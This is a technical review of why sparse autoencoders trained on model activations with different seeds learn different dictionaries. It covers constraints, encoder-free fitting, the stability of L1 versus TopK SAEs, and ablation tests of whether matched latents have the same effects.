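If the training loss allows too many dictionaries, one remedy is to add constraints. In an ordinary SAE, a latent's encoder row and decoder direction can diverge. *Aligned Training* (2026) ties them together with a simple constraint, $e_i \cdot a_i = 1$. On Gemma-2-2B, TopK SAEs with this constraint agreed better across seeds than standard ones from early in training onwards.

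*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* instead adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Because the decoder directions have a fixed length, the penalty acts only on the encoder. The tests used TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents for Pythia-70M and three seeds. Among live latents, the share that passed Paulo and Belrose's strict rule rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent, and the mean best cosine rose from at most 0.32 to about 0.7.

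The penalty also killed about 90 percent of the latents, leaving 1,699 alive in the SAE with 40 active latents per token. If 35 percent of those are shared, that is about 600 latents, compared with at most 330 or so before. The number of shared latents therefore roughly doubled, or a little more, while the percentage rose more than tenfold.

The study suggests that most of the gain comes from the smaller effective dictionary. Training an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 latents would test this, but the study leaves that comparison to future work. Its results on images of handwritten digits also depend on the measure. The penalty raised the strictly shared fraction of live latents from 1.7 to 22.5 percent, but the mean best cosine fell from 0.48 to 0.39, and the share of latents with a decoder cosine above 0.7 also fell. The strict rule also counts encoder agreement, so a penalty on the encoder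 may well improve that measure most.

I also doubt that the unregularised SAEs in this study were a strong baseline. Lim and colleagues used the same model and layer with half as many latents and no weight penalty, and reached a mean best cosine of 0.79, higher than the regularised SAEs scored here. The two studies differ in more than one setting, but the unregularised SAEs' mean of 0.32 seems more likely to reflect an early stage of training than a limit of TopK.

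### Replacing the encoder

An SAE's encoder has to produce the codes in one step, and they are often not the best codes for its own dictionary. *Beyond SAEs* blames some of the disagreement between seeds on this, since poor codes lead to poor updates of the decoder directions. Its method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), drops the encoder. For each activation vector, it searches for the non-negative codes that minimise

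$$\tfrac12\Bigl\|x - c - \sum_i z_i a_i\Bigr\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The search alternates between taking a small step that lowers the reconstruction error and subtracting a fixed amount from every code, setting any negative results to zero. The L1 penalty makes the surviving codes too small, so ConSDL keeps the same active latents and refits their codes without the penalty before updating the decoder. An extra term in the loss discourages latents with very similar directions from firing together.

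On artificial data with known directions, ConSDL recovered both directions and codes almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including some in which every ordinary SAE did badly. Across methods and settings, agreement between seeds had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true directions. On the activations of two vision and two language models, ConSDL's agreement between dictionaries was 17.6 percent higher than the average of six kinds of SAE, and its agreement between codes was 35.9 percent higher.

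This is good evidence that some of the disagreement comes from flaws in the SAEs. The artificial data had a correct dictionary, and the usual training methods failed to find it. But the data were exact sparse sums of randomly chosen, nearly perpendicular directions, the case where we would expect a unique sparse dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues' synthetic plane breaks that condition and would be a harder and more relevant test for ConSDL.

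### Why L1 SAEs have so few unstable latents

The kind of SAE affects disagreement between seeds more than the length of training does. The table gives Gerasimov and colleagues' results at layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents in every SAE. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several numbers of active latents.

| Kind of SAE | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
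|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

L1 SAEs have almost no unstable latents, but at similar sparsity they leave about 1.5 times as much variance unexplained as TopK SAEs do. Gerasimov and colleagues call this a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. JumpReLU with 93 active latents explains as much variance as TopK with 80 and has a third as many unstable latents, so the trade-off isn't strict.

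The gap in explained variance may also come less from the L1 dictionary than from its codes, which the L1 penalty shrinks. *Beyond SAEs* reports an experiment that kept the decoders of trained SAEs fixed and computed better codes for each input. With 3,072 true directions, explained variance rose from 0.66 to 0.89 for the L1 SAE and from 0.81 to 0.92 for TopK, so most of the gap disappeared. With twice as many true directions, the L1 SAE ended well ahead. The data were artificial, but one could do the same with the GPT-2 dictionaries, and better codes would not change how stable the L1 SAEs are.

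High explained variance doesn't show that an SAE has learned the right directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a synthetic test in which SAEs explained 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 9 percent of the true features.

The stability of L1 SAEs may mean that the penalty finds the model's real axes. The tiles that Delisle and Tan found illustrate how it could. For TopK, a pair of tiles at any angle $\theta$ to the dominant direction is equally good. But to reconstruct one unit of that direction, the pair's codes must add up to $1/\cos\theta$, which is 2 at 60 degrees and 5.8 at 80 degrees, while a single latent along the direction needs a code of only 1. An L1 penalty therefore rules out the tiles and favours the direction that the data contain.

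The other possibility is that the penalty selects the same arbitrary basis every time. Suppose the data form an elongated Gaussian cloud in a plane, with a standard deviation of 3 along one axis and 1 along the other. This cloud has no sparse structure. Suppose also that the SAE has four latents, which point in both directions along two perpendicular lines. It can reconstruct the data exactly with two active latents however the lines are oriented, so TopK doesn't favor any orientation. But the average sum of the codes is 3.19 when the lines follow the axes of the cloud and 3.57 when they are turned by 45 degrees. Of these orientations, an L1 penalty therefore selects the principal axes with any seed, and two runs would agree perfectly on directions that don't correspond to any real features.

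Constraints can always produce this kind of empty agreement. In an extreme case, if every run had the same random decoder and training couldn't change it, all the dictionaries would be identical. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* didn't compare seeds, but it tested SAEs whose directions or firing patterns stayed random. They scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, against 0.90 for trained SAEs. Dictionaries could therefore agree perfectly and have plausible explanations even though their directions were meaningless.

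### Telling real axes from a consistent choice

Data with known directions allow a direct check, but the results so far conflict. In Song and colleagues' 8-dimensional toy problem, TopK recovered the true directions and L1 training did little better than chance. *Beyond SAEs* used 768 dimensions and found the reverse as the number of true directions grew. The table gives the average cosine with the true directions when all are equally common.

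| True directions | L1 SAE | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| about 3,000 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| about 6,000 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| about 9,000 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| about 12,000 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

In the last row, TopK is barely above the roughly 0.14 that random directions would reach. This favours the explanation that L1 SAEs are stable because they find something real. However, training length could also partly explain the result. These SAEs were trained on a million data points, five times each, and Liu's much smaller TopK SAEs were still converging after more examples than that, so TopK might simply converge more slowly.

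Real activations need other tests, such as training L1 SAEs on Gaussian data with the same covariance, as Li did for image models. If these SAEs agreed across seeds as much as those trained on the real activations, the penalty and the covariance would be enough to explain the agreement. Gerasimov and colleagues ran a related control with a randomly initialised GPT-2, but they describe it only for their main TopK setup.

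One could also stretch the activations by a known linear map, train new L1 SAEs on them, and undo the map on the decoder directions. If every activation is a sum of a few true directions, the map stretches those directions too, and undoing it recovers them. This doesn't work for principal axes, because the principal axes of the stretched activations are not the original axes stretched. The map would have to be mild, since it also changes how strongly the L1 penalty affects each latent.

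A third test is to match L1 latents with the stable latents of TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. The three kinds of SAE tend towards different dictionaries, so a direction that recurs in all of them is unlikely to be a side effect of one penalty. Gerasimov and colleagues measure stability only between seeds of the same kind of SAE, so their results can't rule out such a side effect.

### A dictionary pooled from many runs

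Gerasimov and colleagues also tried to build a stable TopK SAE without changing the training loss. They pooled the latents of several runs, skipping any latent whose cosine similarity to one already in the pool was at least 0.7, and estimated how often each pooled latent reappeared. They then initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

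The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents, even when the pool came from a modest number of runs. An SAE built from the 16,384 least frequent latents did worse than one trained from random weights for the same length of time. The drop in unstable latents is partly circular, because the latents were selected for recurring. The explained variance is more informative because it shows that a dictionary with few unstable latents can reconstruct about as well as a standard one, although training from random weights doesn't produce such a dictionary.

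That is evidence against the idea that a TopK SAE must contain many unstable latents. It also fits the suspicion that single runs stop at different local minima, each missing some directions that other runs find. In the run that Gerasimov and colleagues show, the selected latents had reappearance probabilities as low as about 0.3, so even this best-of-many dictionary included directions that most runs lack.

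During the brief training, however, some latents in the pooled dictionary moved to directions with lower reappearance probabilities. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that less reproducible directions can be useful for reconstruction and aren't merely random artefacts. This is plausible, since the training loss moved the latents there from more reproducible directions. It is less clear whether the new directions are real features or arbitrary ones that fill a gap. One could test this by repeating the brief training from the same pool with the data in a different order each time. Latents that always moved to the same direction would be evidence that the direction isn't arbitrary, while latents that scattered within a common subspace would suggest that their axes are.

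### Isolated latents fail to recur

Lim and colleagues can predict much of the disagreement from a single run. Their best predictor is crowding, the average cosine between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Isolated latents tend not to recur across seeds. The researchers had expected the opposite, thinking that every seed would find an isolated direction and that a crowded region would leave room for rotation. Crowding and five other statistics, such as how often and how strongly a latent fires, together reached an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for firing frequency alone.

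This counts against one version of the shared-subspace view, in which unstable latents come from small subspaces packed with more latents than dimensions. Such latents should be crowded. In the synthetic plane, where 20 directions share two dimensions, evenly spread latents would have a crowding of about 0.53, which is very high. If unstable latents in language models are instead isolated, they probably don't come from such subspaces. They could still be interchangeable axes in subspaces with about as many latents as dimensions, since latents there can be perpendicular to each other. They could also lie in one large region. Among about 1,600 random directions in 500 dimensions, each direction's highest cosine with any other is typically only about 0.15, so the unstable latents in GPT-2 can occupy fewer dimensions than the stable ones without being crowded.

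Isolated latents may simply not have finished training. Random directions in hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a latent that has moved little from its random starting direction will be isolated and have no partner in another run. The statistics also separated stable from unstable latents best early in training, with an AUROC of 0.937 after 50 million tokens, when many latents were presumably still close to where they began. Comparing each latent's final direction with its initial one would test this explanation. Incomplete training can't explain everything, though, because the unstable latents in GPT-2 are clearly more concentrated than random directions.

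### Small dictionaries agree easily

Very small SAEs disagree much less across seeds. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used an SAE with 15 latents to sort the sentences in a model's written reasoning into types. They averaged the activations over each sentence, so each latent stands for a kind of reasoning step rather than a pattern in single tokens. Across five seeds, an average of 14 of the 15 latents (93.3 percent) had a one-to-one partner with a cosine similarity above 0.7, and the mean cosine similarity was 0.886. The runs agreed even though they stopped at different points, between epochs 17 and 35.

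Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the geometry of the activations, not the seed, determines their categories. That seems right, and it supports using such an SAE as a reproducible way to sort sentences, but reproducibility doesn't make the 15 latents units of the model. An SAE with far fewer latents than dimensions has to use them for the broadest differences in the data, which are the same for every seed. Principal component analysis is even more reproducible, because the data normally determine the components completely, yet few people would call those components the model's features. Small SAEs don't always agree across seeds, either. Song and colleagues' SAEs with 80 latents for 800 equally common directions scored only 0.60 between seeds, perhaps because no small set of directions stood out as the ones to learn.

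## Do matched latents and groups do the same work in the model?

Someone who steers a model with a latent, or uses it as a node in a circuit, cares about how it affects the output. Similar directions don't guarantee similar effects, and the null-calibrated study found that matched latents agreed less in function than in direction. A functional test compares effects directly by removing a latent learned in one run, recording how the model's output changes, and doing the same with the latent's partner from another run.

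### Comparing the effects of two edits

Li defines such a test for one layer of a model. Let $h$ be the activations at that layer and $g$ the layers after it. A latent with code $z_i$ and direction $a_i$ adds $z_i a_i$ to each activation vector, so removing it changes the output by

$$\delta_i = g(h - z_i a_i) - g(h)$$

Its partner in the other SAE has direction $b_j$ and a code computed by that SAE's own encoder. Removing the partner changes the output by $\delta'_j$. The output error compares the two changes over many inputs:

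$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta'_j - \delta_i\|^2}{\sum \|\delta_i\|^2}$$

The error is 0 if both edits have the same effect and 1 if removing the partner does nothing. A pair passes if its error is at most 0.25, which means the difference between the effects is at most half as long as the first effect. One can also replace a latent's contribution with its partner's and check that the output stays the same. If the later layers are linear, this gives the same error.

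Two latents can have the same decoder direction and still fail the test. Suppose one fires on the word "Monday" and the other on legal citations, equally often and equally strongly. Removing them changes the activations in different places. If the later layers are linear, the error is 2, which is worse than removing nothing from the second run. Li created this situation by shuffling the encoder rows in copies of trained SAEs. Every latent kept a partner with a decoder cosine of 1, but none of the 640 pairs in any setting passed. *Features of SAEs are universal* describes a related failure between separately trained transformers, where the average best cosine is about 0.9 but one model's SAE encodes the other's activations very badly.

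Latents that point in different directions can also have the same effect on the output. Suppose the output depends only on the first coordinate of a three-dimensional activation. The directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8) have a cosine of only 0.36, but if both latents have the same codes, removing either one lowers the first coordinate by the same amount.

At the edited layer itself, before any later layers run, Li shows that the error is

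$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two latents' lists of codes over all tokens, and $r$ is the length of the partner's list divided by the length of the first latent's. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the lowest possible error is $1 - c^2\rho^2$. A pair at the usual threshold of 0.7 therefore has an error of at least 0.51, even if the latents fire in perfect proportion. To pass at this layer, the product $c\rho$ must be at least 0.87. A cosine of 0.7 is a much weaker requirement than having nearly the same effect, unless the later layers ignore most of the difference.

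### Ablations in two image models

Li ran the output test on DINOv2 and SigLIP, 12-layer image models that divide an image into patches and represent each patch by a vector. For each setting, Li trained five SAEs with an L1 penalty. The seed determined both the initial weights and the order of the training data. Li then sampled 128 latents from each SAE and matched them one-to-one with latents in each of the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting. The table shows how many pairs passed on 500 images not used to train the SAEs. A close match is a pair whose decoder and encoder cosines are both above 0.7.

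| Model and layer | Latents | Close matches | Pairs that pass | Close matches that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 20% | 12% | 59% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 51% | 41% | 80% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 79% | 70% | 89% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 52% | 41% | 79% |

A count of close matches thus overstates how many pairs do the same work, most of all at layer 6. But it misses very few such pairs, since only 3 of 5,073 weaker matches passed across the four settings. A stricter or looser tolerance doesn't change these results much. At layer 6, the share that passes is 7.5 percent with a tolerance of 0.1 and 16.3 percent with a tolerance of 0.5.

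With 6,144 latents, the share of DINOv2 pairs that pass rises from 11.9 percent at layer 6 to 40.5 percent at layer 11. The comparison is slightly unequal because Li used the layer 11 setting to develop the test. Most of the rise comes from the number of close matches, which is 2.5 times as high at layer 11, while the chance that a close match passes is only 1.3 times as high. Sparsity may be part of the reason. The layer 6 SAEs had an average of 552 active latents per token, which is too many for the spark condition to hold in DINOv2's 768-dimensional activations.

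More varied training data might also raise the share of pairs that pass. Each DINOv2 SAE trained on 4,000 images, or about a million activation vectors, and used each vector about 80 times. In experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, more data increased the share of matched latents.

Some latents reliably reproduce in this functional sense. At layer 6, 50 of the 640 sampled latents passed with their partners in all four other SAEs. If every latent had the same 12 percent chance of passing with each partner, we would expect none or one to pass with all four. At layer 11, in SAEs with 3,072 latents, 368 of the 640 sampled latents passed with all four.

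The error at the edited layer predicts the result of the full test well. In the three main settings (all but the one used for development), the prediction was wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs. So the later layers rarely compensate for a difference between two latents or turn a small difference into a large one. One exception is a pair at layer 11 of DINOv2 with an error of about 0.18 at the edited layer and 0.45 at the output, a gap that persisted on new images.

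Li's image models return a whole vector for every patch, so a difference is less likely to leave the output unchanged than in the three-dimensional example, where the output ignores two coordinates. The same may not be true of a test that measures only one aspect of a language model's output, such as the probability of a particular word.

### Replacing one latent with several

If the other run has split a latent into several narrower ones, the latent's best single match may fail the test while the narrower latents together pass. To check this, Li first combined up to eight latents from the other SAE at full strength, adding them one at a time and choosing whichever most improved the fit to the original latent's contribution. Li also fitted a weighted sum of all the latents in the other SAE. Both methods used separate images for fitting and testing.

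| Model and layer | Latents | Single partner passes | Up to eight latents pass | Weighted sum passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 | 304 | 345 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 | 1,795 | 1,852 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 | 1,058 | 1,104 |

Using a weighted sum of several latents hardly helps. It passed for only 17 of the 3,814 pairs in these settings that weren't close matches. This is direct evidence against simple splitting between seeds, at least for L1 SAEs on these image models, because if several narrow latents added up to the original one, their weighted sum should have passed.

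This test could still miss absorption. In the earlier "lion" example, run A's letter L latent contributes $2u$ and its "lion" latent contributes $v$, while run B's "lion" latent contributes all of $2u + v$. The layer error between the two "lion" latents is 4. Scaling B's latent down by the best factor still leaves an error of 0.8, and B's letter L latent can't cancel the unwanted part because it doesn't fire on "lion". But removing both latents in each run produces identical edits, so the error is 0. The two pairs do the same work, although a replacement for A's "lion" latent alone would fail.

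### How much the unstable latents matter

The latents that differ between two runs may hardly affect the model. To compare the effects of stable and unstable latents in GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues masked $N$ randomly chosen stable latents or $4N$ unstable ones by setting their codes to zero, with ten random draws for each $N$. They measured how much explained variance fell. They also replaced the model's activations with the masked reconstruction and measured the change in next-token loss, which is higher when the model predicts the next token less well.

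Masking unstable latents changed both measures only slightly, while masking far fewer stable latents did much more damage. Firing frequency doesn't explain the difference. Stable latents fire on 0.44 percent of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18 percent, so masking four times as many unstable latents still removes about 1.6 times as many activations. Activation strength could explain part of the difference, since more of the stable latents fire very strongly.

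Judging by their firing rates, unstable latents also make up little of the code. Of the 64 latents active on a typical token, about 3 are unstable, 38 are stable, and the remaining 23 or so are intermediate. The masking experiment leaves out the intermediate latents, although they account for most of the failures to find a partner. So it would be wrong to conclude that most of the disagreement between seeds concerns unimportant latents.

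Unstable latents fire so rarely that masking one could badly damage the model's predictions where it fires and still hardly change the loss averaged over all tokens. Measuring the loss only where the masked latents fire would be a better test for studying a rare behavior.

### What stable and unstable latents respond to

The two kinds of latent also respond to different things. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the variety of tokens on which each latent fires by their entropy:

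$$H_i = -\sum_v \pi_i(v)\ln \pi_i(v)$$

where $\pi_i(v)$ is the share of latent $i$'s activations that fall on token $v$. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally often on eight tokens has an entropy of about 2.1.

Unstable latents include some for punctuation and formatting, as well as those for the spelling patterns described earlier. Stable latents represent anything from single words or close synonyms to broader ideas with many possible wordings. One stable latent fires on "so as to" and similar phrases that express purpose.

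GPT-5 could usually recognise the difference from the explanations alone. After seeing 50 examples of each kind, it sorted 100 new explanations by kind with 88 percent accuracy, without being told what the two kinds were. Stable latents were also about 4.5 times as likely to have an explanation that perfectly predicted which test passages would activate them.

In these results, matching the subspace that unstable latents occupy removes some of the apparent disagreement between runs, but mostly for latents that contribute little to the model's average prediction. Whether the unstable latents agree between runs therefore matters little for explaining the model's main behavior.

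The region itself can still be important. By effective rank, the unstable latents use about 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and stable latents contribute along many of the same dimensions. Removing the whole region would therefore do far more damage than masking the unstable latents. The masking experiment measures only what the unstable latents add to the region.

In Li's image models, too, reproducible latents often account for more of the activations. In nine of the ten SAEs with 6,144 latents in the two main settings, the sampled latents that passed in all four other runs reconstructed more variance than any of 200 random sets of the same size from the sample. This was true of only one of the five SAEs with 3,072 latents, and in two of those five, most of the random sets did better. So the link between reproducibility and importance may not be general.

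### Localized effects in physics networks

*PhysSAE* claims that effects can be stable even when individual latents aren't. It studies small networks trained to solve differential equations, such as those for heat flow and waves. Each network takes a position and a time and returns the solution's value there. The study uses three networks for each of six problems and three SAEs for each network. Each SAE has 512 latents for 128-dimensional activations.

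The three SAEs of a network agree very little. Their one-to-one matches have an average cosine of 0.353, and only 1.5 percent of pairs have a cosine above 0.7. Random dictionaries of this size would average no more than about 0.27. The low agreement is unsurprising because 77 to 141 latents are active at once, while the spark condition allows at most 64 in 128 dimensions.

For each physical quantity, such as the slope of the solution, *PhysSAE* removes the latent whose activations correlate most strongly with that quantity. It then measures the smallest share of positions and times that contains 80 percent of the change in the output. This share averaged 32 percent, compared with 59 percent for principal components removed in the same way. The paper reports that the share varies little and concludes that such localized effects belong to the network rather than to a particular SAE.

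The evidence doesn't support that conclusion about seeds. The study measures the effects using only the first of each network's three SAEs, so the reported stability is across networks trained from different seeds, not across SAEs trained on the same network. It also reports a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of the six problems, but the table it cites lists values from 0.11 to 0.33 for all six. Those values may include differences between physical quantities, in which case they don't measure the variation between seeds.

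The comparison with control latents is also unclear. By the paper's formula, a negative score means the selected latent has a more localized effect than similarly active latents, but the text treats positive scores as an advantage. Four of the six average scores are positive.

There is a more basic problem with using localization as a functional test. In these networks, the output is a linear function of the activations that the SAE reads. With $w$ as the output weights, removing a latent therefore changes the output at position $x$ and time $t$ by

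$$-z_i(x,t)\,(w \cdot a_i)$$

The factor $w \cdot a_i$ is the same everywhere, so the change is proportional to the latent's activation at each point. Two latents can each affect a fifth of the domain without affecting the same fifth. A direct test would compare the output changes of latents from the three SAEs of one network, as Li did. Because the output is usually a single number, latents with quite different directions could easily pass this test, as in the three-dimensional example.

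### Transferring an edit of a whole group

Nobody seems to have edited a whole group or subspace in one run and made the corresponding edit in another. Li's weighted sums come closest, but they replace only one latent. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, the anonymous submission *Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders* tests its matches by ablation and substitution.

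One could extend the output test to groups without much difficulty. A researcher would find groups in each run separately, pair them by the texts on which they fire, and then remove all the contributions of a group $G$ at once on new texts:

$$h \;\longrightarrow\; h - \sum_{i \in G} z_i a_i$$

The output error would then compare this edit with the same edit for the matching group. In the invented runs that split the days of the week differently, suppose every day latent adds the same vector on each day it covers. The first run's latent for Monday to Thursday and its closest partner, which covers Sunday to Tuesday, differ on three days. If all days are equally common, their error at the edited layer is 0.75. The two groups remove the same vector on all seven days, so their error is 0.

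Larger groups would pass more easily even without a real correspondence. For example, removing every latent would remove most of each activation vector in both runs, so the effects would be similar however each dictionary divides the activation among its latents. Matched groups should therefore be compared with random groups of the same size that fire about as often. Excluding latents that already pass individually would also help, since a few strong ones could make an otherwise mismatched group pass.

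A subspace needs a different edit, which replaces the part of each activation vector inside the subspace with its average:

$$h \;\longrightarrow\; h - P(h - \bar h)$$

Here $P$ is the projection onto the subspace and $\bar h$ is the average activation vector. This edit also removes what latents outside the group contribute along the same directions. It would be most informative for small subspaces, such as one spanned by a few latents that often fire together. With the 500-dimensional region of GPT-2's unstable latents, both edits would damage the model so much that similar effects would prove little.

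Principal components and SAEs trained on Gaussian data with the same covariance, both proposed earlier as controls for subspace overlap, would work here too. If matched subspaces had more similar effects than these controls, the result would be hard to attribute to the data's covariance alone. If editing matched subspaces had similar effects in both runs but editing matched groups didn't, the matched groups would represent different parts of a shared subspace. If editing matched groups also had similar effects but editing matched individual latents didn't, the groups would be doing the same work in both runs.
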